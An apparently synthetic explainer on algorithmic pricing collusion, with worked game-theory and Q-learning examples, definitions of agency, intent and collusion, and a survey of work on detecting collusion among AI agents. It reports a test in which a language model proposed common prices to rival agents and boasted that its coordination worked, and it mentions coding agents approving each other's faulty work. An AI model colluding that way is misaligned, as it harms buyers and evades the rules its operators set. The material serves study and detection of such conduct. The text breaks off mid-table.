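# Telling strategic behaviour from local optimisation in systems of learning agents

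## What the two kinds of agent are, with a worked pricing example

Learning agents are programs that adjust their actions based on their results. Online shops use them to set prices, advertisers use them to bid in auctions, and some software teams have several language models work on one codebase. Most of these agents operate alongside other learning agents, and their combined result can be bad even when each one does roughly what its owner wanted. For example, prices may stay high, or the shared code may stop working. These are aggregate failures, meaning bad results of the whole system, regardless of what the individual agents were doing.

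A local optimiser improves its own objective and treats other agents' behaviour as part of the environment, much as a farmer treats the weather. A strategic agent chooses its actions for their effect on what other agents do. The terms for distinguishing the two come mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Much of the evidence comes from pricing.

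Suppose two firms sell similar products and each lets a learning program set its prices. The firms never contact each other, but after some months both programs charge well above the competitive price and keep doing so. The programs may be colluding, with each keeping its price up because the other would respond to a cut with a cut of its own. Or each may have failed to find a lower price that would earn it more profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) faced this question in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* after running pricing programs against each other in simulated markets.

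### Two sellers, two prices

In the simplest model, two sellers each choose a high or low price. These are one seller's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 0 |
| Seller charges low | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which only the order of the payoffs matters. In the general form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), undercutting alone has the highest payoff (here 5), followed by joint restraint (3), joint undercutting (1) and holding out alone (0).

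An agent's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the others do. If the rival charges the high price, the best response is the low price, which earns 5 instead of 3. If the rival charges the low price, the best response is still the low price, which earns 1 instead of 0. The high price is therefore a dominated action, meaning that another action earns more whatever the rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which every agent is playing a best response. In this game's only Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge the low price and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both charged the high price.

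All of that concerns a single round. Real sellers meet many times, in what game theorists call a repeated game, so a seller can let today's price depend on what the rival did yesterday. A price cut today may then reduce the seller's profit tomorrow. How much that future loss matters to the agent depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the next round's payoff to compare it with this round's. δ can reflect either an interest rate or a fixed chance that the game ends after each round, and the arithmetic is the same.

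Suppose the rival charges the high price until it sees a cut, then charges the low price forever. A seller that never cuts earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A seller that cuts earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Never cutting earns at least as much when δ is 0.5 or more. With δ at 0.9, never cutting earns 30 and cutting earns 14. With δ at 0.3, never cutting earns about 4.3 and cutting earns about 5.4.

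So a patient agent can have a good reason to keep choosing an action that is dominated in the single round. This point dates back to the game's origin in 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. John Nash commented briefly on their draft report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from open-ended ones, and noted that permanent retaliation is an equilibrium in open-ended games.

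### The same problem with a full range of prices

Two prices are too few to measure how far a market has drifted from competition. Most simulation work on pricing programs therefore uses a somewhat richer market with what economists call logit demand. Each buyer chooses between product 1, product 2 and buying nothing (the outside option). Every option has a weight, and an option's share of the buyers is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Here each product has quality 2, each unit costs 1 to make, and a product at price p has the weight e^(4(2 − p)). The outside option has quality 0 and costs nothing, so its weight is 1. Seller 1's share is then

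q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [ e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1 ]

and its profit per period is (p₁ − 1) × q₁, with the number of buyers set to one. The 4 is the price sensitivity: the larger it is, the faster buyers move to the cheaper product. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, write the market this way. Other papers divide by a differentiation parameter of 0.25, which comes to the same thing.

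To find the competitive price, take a seller that raises its price by a tiny amount. It gains that amount on every unit it still sells, so the gain is proportional to q₁. It also loses some buyers, at a rate of 4q₁(1 − q₁) under logit demand, and with each of them a margin of p₁ − 1. At a best response the gain and the loss balance, which gives

p₁ = 1 + 1 / (4(1 − q₁)).

When both sellers satisfy this condition, they are in the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Solving the condition numerically with equal prices gives a price of 1.473, at which each seller serves 47.1% of the buyers and earns 0.223.

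A single owner of both products would consider the effect of raising both prices together. No buyer then switches between the products, so sales fall only because some people stop buying. Each product loses buyers at the slower rate of 4q(1 − 2q), and the condition becomes p = 1 + 1/(4(1 − 2q)). Its solution is the monopoly price, 1.925, which gives a profit of 0.337 per product. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) reports the same prices and profits for this market.

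Any price above 1.473 is supra-competitive, whatever the cause. To express how far above competition a market has ended up, Calvano and colleagues use a profit-gain index, which is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Two sellers who both charge 1.80 earn 0.3266 each, so their index is (0.3266 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.905.

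| Both sellers charge | Each seller's share of buyers | Profit per seller | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 47.1% | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 40.8% | 0.327 | 0.905 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5% | 0.337 | 1 |

At 1.80, the price is 72% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but the sellers already earn 90% of the extra profit because the profit curve is nearly flat close to its top. An index of 0.9 can therefore occur at a price well below the monopoly level. At that price, the share of customers who buy something has already fallen to about 82%, from about 94% at the competitive price.

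Suppose one of these sellers and its rival both charge 1.80. If the rival stays there, the seller's best response is 1.61, which earns it 0.364 instead of 0.327, about 11% more, and cuts the rival's earnings to 0.225. If the rival then plays its own best response, it charges 1.53, the first seller answers with 1.50, the rival with 1.48, and the two prices approach 1.473. Competent local optimisers that take turns like this compete the high price away in a few moves.

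A price of 1.80 is a dominated action here, as the high price was in the small game, because 1.67 earns more against every rival price up to the monopoly level. It earns 0.173 rather than 0.137 if the rival charges 1.43, and 0.412 rather than 0.389 if the rival charges 1.925. Nisan and Zerah conclude that an agent that keeps playing such a price is either optimising badly or taking part in some long-run cooperation. Cooperation does not require much patience in this market. If the rival would respond to a cut by moving to 1.473 permanently, staying at 1.80 is the better choice for any discount factor above about 0.26. Calvano and colleagues put the corresponding figure for the full monopoly price at about 0.4.

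### How a program finds its price

A pricing program in these studies has a list of permitted prices and a record of what happened when it tried them, but it starts without any of the formulas above. Researchers have most studied Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. The state is whatever the program remembers, such as the prices both sellers charged last period. The program stores these estimates in a table with a row for each state and a column for each price.

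After charging price a in state s, earning a profit π and arriving in a new state s′, the program changes one entry of the table:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × (largest entry in row s′) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the newest experience shifts the old estimate. The term in square brackets is this period's profit plus the discounted value of the program's new position.

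Take α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, and let both sellers have charged 1.80 last period. Suppose the entry for a cut to 1.61 currently stands at 3.00. The program makes the cut, earns 0.364, and lands in a state whose best entry is 2.50. The new entry is 0.85 × 3.00 + 0.15 × (0.364 + 0.9 × 2.50), or about 2.94. The estimate fell even though the cut earned a good profit, because it led to a state with lower values in its row of the table. Nothing in the calculation refers to a competitor, and Q-learning treats the rival's last price like any other fact about the state of the world.

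A program that always charged the price with the highest entry might never discover that another one was better, so it must also explore by sometimes picking a price at random. Exploration costs profit while it lasts. A common scheme starts with purely random prices and lets the share of random choices decay as e^(−βt), where t counts the periods. At β = 0.000004, one of the settings that Calvano and colleagues examine closely, the program still picks at random two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2% of the time after a million. The decay is slow because each period updates only one table entry, and with 15 permitted prices and a memory of one period there are 225 states and 3,375 entries.

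Q-learning with enough exploration converges on the best policy for a single agent in an environment whose rules do not change. That condition fails when a rival is also learning. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls the method misspecified for this use, because the rival's behaviour depends on more than the one period of prices in the state. The table entries then keep adjusting as the rival changes, and when exploration fades they may settle at values that suited the way the rival used to behave.

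The market at 1.80 shows what can hang on those values. With δ = 0.9, charging 1.80 for ever alongside a rival who does the same is worth 0.327/(1 − 0.9), about 3.27. What a cut to 1.61 is worth depends entirely on the rival:

- If the rival answers by charging 1.473 from then on, the seller gets 0.364 once and at best 0.223 a period afterwards, worth about 2.37 in all. Staying at 1.80 is correct.
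- If the rival would go on charging 1.80 regardless, the seller gets 0.364 every period, worth about 3.64. Staying at 1.80 is a mistake, and the program makes it because its entry for the cut is too low.

A program in either position charges 1.80 every period. The first is a strategic agent in the sense used here, even though nobody wrote code for retaliation, because it avoids cutting its price on account of how the rival would respond. The second is a local optimiser that has optimised poorly. Knowing that a program uses Q-learning is not enough to tell which kind it is. Neither is knowing that it places a large weight on the future, since a far-sighted program can misjudge the value of a cut as easily as a short-sighted one.

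### Regret, a yardstick that holds the rival still

Since the poor optimiser is leaving money on the table, one might hope to catch it by measuring the money. Computer scientists have a standard measure for this, external regret: how much more an agent would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, holding the others' play fixed. Hartline gives it as an average per round. Over n rounds, where uₜ(a) is what action a would have paid in round t and aₜ is the action the agent really took,

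external regret = (1/n) × [ maxₐ Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ) ].

In the small game, if both sellers charged the high price in every round, each earned 3 a round. A seller that had charged the low price alone would have earned 5, so its regret is 2 a round. In the logit market, when both sellers charge 1.80, a seller earns 0.327 a period and could have earned 0.364 with a different price, so its regret is about 0.037 a period.

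Both sellers in the comparison above have that same regret of 0.037. The seller whose rival would never have reacted missed out on real profit, but the seller whose rival would have retaliated could not have earned that profit. External regret is calculated by holding the others' behaviour fixed, as a local optimiser does, so a high value is equally consistent with a mistake and with a truce that the sellers are keeping.

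A low value is not conclusive evidence of competition either. Nisan and Zerah prove that two sellers can both drive their external regret towards zero and still charge prices as high as one likes, in a version of the logit market where buyers have no outside option. The sellers usually both charge one high price, but in rare rounds they both charge a far higher one, and they earn half their profit in each situation. A seller that switched to any single fixed price could take nearly the whole market in one situation but would lose most of its earnings in the other, so it would gain nothing overall. The result shows that some such pair of learners exists, but when Nisan and Zerah ran two textbook regret-minimising methods in the market with the outside option, both went to the competitive price.

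### The same price from either kind of agent

Blundering local optimisers turn up readily in simulations, even though a firm would presumably notice a program that priced badly. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) uses the prisoner's dilemma with a high and a low price, and gives both sellers simple learners that record only their own past prices and profits. These programs have no information that a rival exists, so they cannot reward or punish one. They still often end up at the high price, and with some learning rules they always do. The Q-learning programs studied by Calvano and colleagues captured between 70% and 90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The researchers concluded from the programs' responses to price cuts that the programs had learned to retaliate. An observer who saw only the final prices from the two experiments would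 have had no grounds for describing the two sets of programs differently.

An agent can also be strategic without retaliating. Suppose that one seller in the logit market fixes its price at 1.65 because it expects the rival, a pure local optimiser, to settle on the best response, 1.55. The rival earns 0.300 and the first seller earns 0.237, both more than the 0.223 each would earn under competition. The first seller chose its price for its effect on the rival, and neither threatened the other. Yet Hartline points out that such a seller looks exactly like one that has posted a high price without knowing whether it is a good one. Both post the same price every day and get the same response from the rival. Whether the strategic seller's conduct counts as collusion depends on the definition, and economists, lawyers and computer scientists do not all use the same one.

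## Choosing a definition of strategic behaviour and of collusion

Suppose three sellers in the logit market all charge 1.80, each against a rival that is a copy of itself.

- The stuck seller keeps an average profit for each price it has tried. It has never tried one below 1.80, so it has no record that 1.61 would earn more.
- The cautious seller is a Q-learning program that remembers last period's prices. It has tried price cuts, and poor periods followed because its copy cut in return.
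- The reasoning seller is a language model. It writes in its notes that the rival would match a cut and both would end up worse off, so it leaves its price alone.

All three pairs are colluding if every price above the competitive level counts as collusion, but perhaps none of them are if collusion requires an agreement. An analyst who picks the definition after seeing the prices can therefore reach almost any verdict. The definition also determines what evidence to collect, because price records may be enough to establish whether a price is too high, but not whether there was an agreement.

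### What an agent has to keep track of

Learning agents differ in how much information they represent about the agents around them. The table gives a rough scale, with storage figures for a seller that has 15 permitted prices and one rival.

| Agent | How it chooses | What it has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | Takes the action that has paid best so far | One average per price, 15 numbers in all |
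| Forward-looking learner | Counts later payoffs too, taking the others' behaviour as given | A value for each price in each state, 3,375 numbers with one period of memory |
| Modeller | Predicts what the others will do and responds to the prediction | A forecast of the rival's price in each state, and how its own profit depends on both prices |
| Shaper | Chooses actions for their effect on how the others learn | An estimate of the rival's learning rule, and of how today's price will change the rival's later behaviour |

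The stuck seller is a payoff maximiser, like the simple learners that Douglas and colleagues studied. The cautious seller is a forward-looking learner. Calvano and colleagues note that computer scientists call its method independent learning. In joint learning, a program instead predicts the other players' actions using some notion of equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues described joint learning in 2020 as still largely unsettled.

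A modeller can work out what would follow from a price cut it has never made. The cautious seller has to make the cut, usually many times, and its table stores a single number for how well the cut turned out. That number would be just as low if demand had happened to fall after each cut.

No point on this scale separates local optimisers from strategic agents. A modeller that forecasts its rival's price and plays the best response is still a local optimiser, because it takes that forecast as given. It becomes strategic when it compares what the rival would do after each of its own possible prices. The cautious seller has no model of a rival, yet it keeps its price up because of what follows a cut, namely the rival's retaliation. It fits both descriptions, since its code treats the rival as part of the environment but its choice depends on the rival's reaction. Classifying it requires an account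 of what it means to act because of an effect.

### Acting because of an effect

Two formal accounts rest on the same idea of changing the effect of an action and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

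To turn this into an experiment, Kenton and colleagues separate one-off changes from lasting ones. In their example, a mouse chooses to go left or right on icy ground and ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese in 70% of trials. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left for one trial, after the mouse has settled into a habit, the mouse still goes right. If the cheese is on the left 90% of the time from then on, the mouse learns to go left, which shows that it was going right because of the cheese.

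The same experiment works on a seller. Suppose the cautious seller's rival stops responding to price cuts and always charges 1.80, while the seller keeps learning. A lasting cut to 1.61 now earns more than staying at 1.80, so a seller that learns properly will cut, which shows that its high price depended on the rival's response. The experimenter can also stop the rival's price from affecting the seller's profit. If the seller then stops adapting to changes in the rival's behaviour, the rival's price mattered only as a means to profit. The stuck seller's copy has no memory and never responded to cuts, so something else must explain the stuck seller's price.

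This works only while the seller can still learn. A trained policy with its learning switched off will not adapt to anything new, and Kenton and colleagues say it is generally not an agent by their definition. They compare it to a thermostat, which would carry on as before if someone changed the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Likewise, once the cautious seller has stopped learning, the verdict applies to the program together with its training.

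A system can meet the definition without having a model of the party it influences. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original tastes. Tom Everitt, a co-author, had proposed this design with other colleagues in 2021 to remove the system's incentive to shift people's opinions. But if engineers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the data, which changes the predictions and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user. The cautious seller's prices depend on its rival's reactions in a similar way, through the profits it records.

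The method has gaps when applied to markets. Its guarantees hold only if every agent plays a best response in every situation, which pricing programs often fail to do. The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. More seriously, the method can miss influence that an agent exerts through its general way of behaving. Kenton and colleagues describe a case in which one agent's action affects only the other's payoff, so the first agent can gain only if the other adapts to its decision rule. Their algorithm does not identify the first agent's action as a decision. This case is close to what a shaper does, so the method could miss the most strategic agents on the scale. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the algorithm can give different answers for two versions of essentially the same causal model, and that it gives a yes-or-no answer where a matter of degree would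 fit better.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an agent as having intended its action to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to burn the garage if he were going to be paid anyway. He would still want to start the fire if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

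For the cautious seller, the relevant outcome is the rival staying at 1.80. By the earlier arithmetic, staying at 1.80 is worth more to the seller than a cut followed by permanent retaliation, but less than a cut that the rival ignores. If the rival were guaranteed to stay at 1.80 after a cut, cutting would therefore be at least as good as staying, so the seller intends to keep the rival's price up. The buyers' loss is a side effect, like Alice's car, because guaranteeing that buyers would be just as badly off after a cut would not make the cut more profitable. Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects that were almost certain, so it would include the buyers' loss.

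Two refinements to the definition matter in markets. An agent can intend several outcomes together when no single one would be reason enough to act. For example, a seller with two rivals might find that a price cut is profitable only if both rivals hold their prices, in which case it intends for both to do so. An agent also intends an outcome only when the outcome depends on its action. If a rival is experimenting and picks a high price at random, the seller did not intend that price.

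It is harder to say what the cautious seller believes. Ward and colleagues' main definition of intention relies on the agent's own picture of cause and effect. In a standard example from philosophy, Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. The cautious seller is in a similar position. Its poor periods come from the rival's retaliation, but nothing in its table represents a rival making choices. Judged by its own picture of cause and effect, it intends to avoid poor periods and has no intentions about the rival.

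Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an observer uses a causal model of the actual world to infer the agent's intention from how it adapts. Under this version, the cautious seller does intend to keep the rival's price up. The two versions agree if the agent adapts only to gain a higher payoff and is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it would still choose well after the relevant changes to its environment. A Q-learning program trained in one market may not be that robust, so the two versions can disagree about this seller. Both versions cover only a single decision, so applying them to a repeated market requires treating the choice of a whole pricing rule as that decision and holding the rival's rule fixed.

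### Four definitions of collusion

Strategic behaviour is a property of an individual agent, but collusion requires at least two agents, and its definitions differ on how those agents must be connected.

The simplest definition counts any price above the competitive level as collusive, however it arose. To apply it, an analyst needs only prices and an estimate of costs and demand. Buyers also lose the same amount whatever went on inside the programs. Waltman and Kaymak used "collusion" this way in a 2008 study of Q-learning programs that chose how much to produce. But Calvano and colleagues point out that those programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and cared only about the current period. Such programs cannot sustain a threat of punishment, so they probably restricted output because they failed to learn.

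Calvano and colleagues add that firms would soon drop a program that optimised so badly, so it would hardly become an antitrust problem.

Firms may not drop it quickly, though, because the stuck seller earns 47% more than it would under competition, and a firm satisfied with its profits may not look for another 11%.

Calvano and colleagues take their definition from Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), which describes collusion as "a reward-punishment scheme designed to provide the incentives" for firms to keep prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues use this definition to separate genuine collusion, in which programs keep their prices up because they anticipate retaliation, from spurious collusion, in which they are simply missing a chance to earn more. "Anticipate"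 is a strong word for programs that are tables of numbers and that, as the same paper notes, have no analytical understanding of their strategic environment. The word fits if anticipating retaliation means only having learned low values for the actions that rivals punish.

This definition explains why a high price lasts even though each seller could gain by cutting its own. It also suits programs better than people, because a pricing program's strategy is written down in the program. In a conference paper, Harrington argues that the law came to rely on evidence of communication because nobody can directly observe why managers price as they do.

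The definition covers less outside the standard case. It leaves out the seller from the earlier example that holds its price at 1.65 to draw its rival's price up, since that seller threatens nobody. It also fits poorly where agents have no reason to compete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes cases in which the agents' interests already coincide and their cooperation harms others. Two coding agents that each benefit from approving the other's faulty work would keep doing so without any threat of punishment.

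A third definition, closer to everyday usage, breaks collusion into a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trace it to a 2023 paper by Foxabbott and colleagues. Related definitions refer to rules. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires secret coordination that departs from the system designer's intended rules, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) requires a coordinated departure from rules or norms. These definitions distinguish innocent parallel behaviour from conspiracy. But a rule-based definition doesn't cover charging 1.80 if nobody wrote a rule against it, and Hammond and colleagues point out that intent is hard to ascribe to simple systems such as trading algorithms.

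Foxabbott and colleagues dropped secrecy and intention from their definition of collusion, because the harm is the same without them. In their weak form of collusion, a change of policies makes every colluder better off and every victim worse off. If buyers count as victims, both sellers raising their price from 1.473 to 1.80 qualifies, whatever caused the rise. The strong form also requires the policies before and after the change to be Nash equilibria. This excludes two sellers stuck at a high price, since either could gain by cutting its price, and brings the definition close to Harrington's.

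Rose and colleagues object that even this version assumes each agent has a known utility, which may not be true of language models. They propose a fourth definition, under which a group colludes when its members have communicated and the communication induces them to take actions that an outside party, such as the platform operator, classes as harmful. This definition makes no claim about what the agents want. Nakamura and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *Colosseum*. Their auditing method treats language-model agents as if they were pursuing a coalition's objective, without claiming that the models compute one.

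The weakness is that Rose and colleagues define communication broadly. They include observing another agent's past actions, so two programs that read each other's posted prices have communicated. Their full definition also requires that the harmful action would disappear without the communication. They drop this condition in practice, because checking it means rerunning the system under different conditions, and accept a correlation between the two instead. Two sellers that can see each other's prices and overcharge for unrelated reasons might then count as colluding.

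### The three sellers compared

The table applies each definition to the three pairs, assuming that the stuck sellers cannot see each other's prices and that the reasoning sellers would carry out the retaliation they expect from each other.

| Criterion | Stuck | Cautious | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price above the competitive level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward-punishment scheme | No | Yes | Yes |
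| Secret agreement, intention and mutual benefit | No | No, there is no agreement | Only if they also agreed |
| Communication followed by harm | No | Yes, through observed prices | Yes, through observed prices |
| Would adapt if the rival stopped responding | No, there is no response to remove | Yes, if it can still learn | Yes, if its reasoning drives its price |
| Intends the rival's restraint, by its own picture of the world | No | No | Yes |
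| Intends the rival's restraint, by its behaviour | No | Yes | Yes, if its reasoning drives its price |

The reasoning seller is harder to classify than it looks, because thinking about a rival is not the same as agreeing with one. The case would be different if the seller made its rival a proposal. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that in a test by the company Andon Labs, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". The seller's written reasoning also needs to be checked against its behaviour. If it would have charged 1.80 whatever it expected its rival to do, its notes about retaliation did not affect the price.

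The definitions disagree about whether the cautious seller is strategic, and which one to use depends on the purpose. Someone assigning blame may care that the seller has no concept of a rival. The behavioural criterion is more useful for finding out what produced a high price. Under this criterion, an agent is strategic if its action depends on how others would respond, whether or not it represents them as agents. The cautious seller is strategic in this sense, and because its copy does punish price cuts, the pair's collusion is genuine.

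The verdict would change if the poor periods had another cause. Suppose the rival happened to be experimenting with low prices while the seller was trying out cuts, and now charges 1.80 whatever the seller does. The seller's table could be exactly the same, but the seller would have no retaliation to avoid. It would be a local optimiser passing up a profitable cut, and the collusion would be spurious.

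## How agents that pursue only their own objective can produce a harmful joint result

A local optimiser that passes up a profitable price cut usually does so because its records are misleading. A seller's profit at a low price depends on its rival's price at the time, so a seller that happens to test low prices while the rival's price is also low will record poor profits for them. It then returns to the high price, although nobody has threatened it. Researchers have described four ways this can happen, and all four affect programs that have no information about a rival.

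### Identical programs that always act alike

In the two-price game, joint restraint pays 3, joint undercutting 1, undercutting alone 5 and holding out alone 0. Suppose both sellers run the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, a textbook way of learning by trial which of several actions pays best. The program gives each price a score, which includes a bonus for prices it has seldom tried:

score = average payoff so far + 5.89 / √(number of times tried)

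The program always tries an untried price first, and otherwise charges the price with the higher score. The constant 5.89 sets how much it explores. The rule involves no chance, so two copies with the same records make the same choice. In the trace below, both copies break the initial tie by choosing the high price.

| Round | High price's score | Low price's score | Both charge | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
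| 1 | untried | untried | High | 3 |
| 2 | 8.89 | untried | Low | 1 |
| 3–4 | 8.89 at first | 6.89 | High | 3 |
| 5 | 6.40 | 6.89 | Low | 1 |
| 6–10 | 6.40 at first | 5.16 | High | 3 |
| 11 | 5.08 | 5.16 | Low | 1 |
| 12–21 | 5.08 at first | 4.40 | High | 3 |
| 22 | 4.39 | 4.40 | Low | 1 |

Every test of the low price pays 1, because both programs test it in the same round. After the ninth test, the low price's score is below 3 and the programs never try it again. Neither program ever records the payoff of 5, because a seller earns it only by undercutting alone. Each program therefore chooses correctly on the evidence it has, which is a payoff of 3 for the high price and 1 for the low price.

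Douglas and colleagues prove that, in any prisoner's dilemma, two copies of any deterministic rule will come to prefer the high price permanently under certain conditions. The copies must start together with empty records, try each price at least once, and use only the number of times they charged each price and the total it earned.

Two UCB programs still settle on the high price if they break the first tie differently. In round 1, the one that chooses the high price earns 0 and the other earns 5 from the low price. In round 2, each tries the other price and earns what its rival earned in round 1, so from round 3 their records match. As they continue to test the same prices at the same time, the low price's average payoff falls from 5 towards 1 and the high price's rises from 0 towards 3. This version of the theorem requires a minimum amount of exploration, so that the programs do not stop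 trying the high price after it first earns 0.

The payoffs determine how closely the sellers must match. Let h be the share of a seller's high-price rounds in which the rival also charged the high price, and l the share of its low-price rounds in which the rival also charged the low price. The high price then averages 3h and the low price averages 5 − 4l, so the high price looks better when

3h + 4l > 5.

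If h and l are equal, they must exceed about 71%. Sellers that choose independently cannot meet the condition. If the rival charges the high price with probability p whatever the seller does, then h = p and l = 1 − p, so the left side is 4 − p, which is always below 5. Douglas and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the low price looks better unless the two sellers' choices are positively correlated.

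Independent random exploration therefore breaks the pattern. An epsilon-greedy program usually charges the price with the better average, but picks a price at random in a fixed share of rounds. If that share is 10% and both sellers favour the high price, each charges the low price in 5% of rounds, usually while its rival charges the high one. The low price then averages 4.80 and the high price 2.85, so the programs switch to the low price. Douglas and colleagues prove that such programs never settle on the high price in the long run, however small the share of random rounds. The result extends to other rules that never stop randomising, provided that their probabilities converge. If both sellers kept alternating in step between a 99% and a 51% chance of charging the high price, their choices would stay correlated, and for some payoffs the high price would continue to average more.

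Permanent randomising is expensive, though, and a firm would normally want its program to explore less as it learns. Either outcome is then possible. Suppose both programs choose prices at random for a set number of rounds, then commit to the price that earned more on average. With one exploratory round, they end up at the high price a quarter of the time. In the researchers' approximation, this probability falls exponentially with more rounds, roughly tenfold for every 25 in this game.

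More exploration does not always help. When the share of random choices shrinks gradually, the programs soon favour the low price and mostly charge it together, so its average payoff approaches 1. They then charge the high price only in exploratory rounds, and the rival does the same in about a quarter of those, so the high price averages about 0.75 and the programs usually settle on the low price. If joint undercutting paid 0.5 instead of 1, they would usually return to the high price, because their early competition would have pulled the low price's average below the high price's.

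Two UCB programs can end at the high price even if they aren't exact copies or don't start in the same round. When Douglas and colleagues gave the two programs different exploration settings, 41% of 73,000 simulated games still ended at the high price. When one program started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38% of 71,000 games did. Small changes in the settings or payoffs could reverse the result, with no clear pattern, so knowing which programs two firms use may not be enough to predict their prices.

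Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, object that earlier demonstrations of high prices without threats relied on programs that were suboptimal by design. This objection is weaker against UCB, which learns the best action in an unchanging environment while losing little money. The programs that reliably compete are the ones that waste money by exploring endlessly.

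### Starting values that are too high

A program can explore without randomness if every entry in its table starts higher than any return it could earn. It charges the price with the highest entry, earns less than the entry predicted, lowers the entry and tries another price. Computer scientists call this optimistic initialisation. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* that Q-learning programs of this kind often settle on prices well above the competitive level.

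A program can get stuck in a market where each unit costs 1 to make, buyers pay up to 2, the cheaper seller serves the whole market, and sellers with equal prices split it. In this example, the program's objective includes only current profit, and its learning rate is 0.3.

1. The entry for a price of 1.70 starts at 1.00. The seller charges 1.70 three times while its rival happens to be cheaper, and earns nothing. The entry falls to 0.70, then 0.49, then 0.34.
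2. Both sellers later arrive at 1.80, where each earns 0.40. The entry for 1.80 falls towards 0.40 and stops there.
3. If all the other entries are below 0.40 by then, the program charges 1.80 for ever.

Against a rival at 1.80, a price of 1.70 would earn 0.70. The program recorded the entry of 0.34 when the rival charged less, and it will never correct that entry because it retries a price only if that price has the highest entry.

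Calvano and colleagues describe two settings in which Asker and his co-authors found that pricing programs kept large margins, even though the only equilibrium was to price at cost. In one, the programs could not base their prices on past prices, so they could not punish a price cut. In the other, they placed no value on future profit, so no punishment could have deterred them. The margins shrank when the researchers added random exploration, and Calvano and colleagues obtained prices close to cost when they used random exploration alone.

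In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto warn against optimistic starting values in environments that change, and a market with another learning seller is always changing. Exploration that fades too early can leave similar gaps in the records. Calvano and colleagues suspect this happened in Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 study, because its random choices died out quickly.

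The final price in such cases depends little on the market. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that once two programs without memory stop exploring, they can keep charging the same price forever, whether it is the most competitive price, the most collusive, or any in between. Their result covers the prisoner's dilemma and a family of games in which the cheaper seller takes the whole market.

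### Estimates that adjust at different speeds

Sellers that explore independently and at random can still become synchronised if they explore rarely. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, trace this to the fact that a Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. It corrects the estimate for the price it currently rates highest almost every round, while its other estimates stay out of date for long periods.

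The table follows two such sellers, A and B, in the two-price game. Each considers only the current round and has a learning rate of 0.1. Both start with an estimate of 3.00 for the high price and 2.90 for the low price. In round 1, A tries the low price at random. After that, each seller charges the price for which it has the higher estimate.

| Round | A charges | B charges | A's estimates afterwards (high, low) | B's estimates afterwards (high, low) |
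|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low, at random | High | 3.00, 3.11 | 2.70, 2.90 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 3.00, 2.90 | 2.70, 2.71 |
| 3 | High | Low | 2.70, 2.90 | 2.70, 2.94 |
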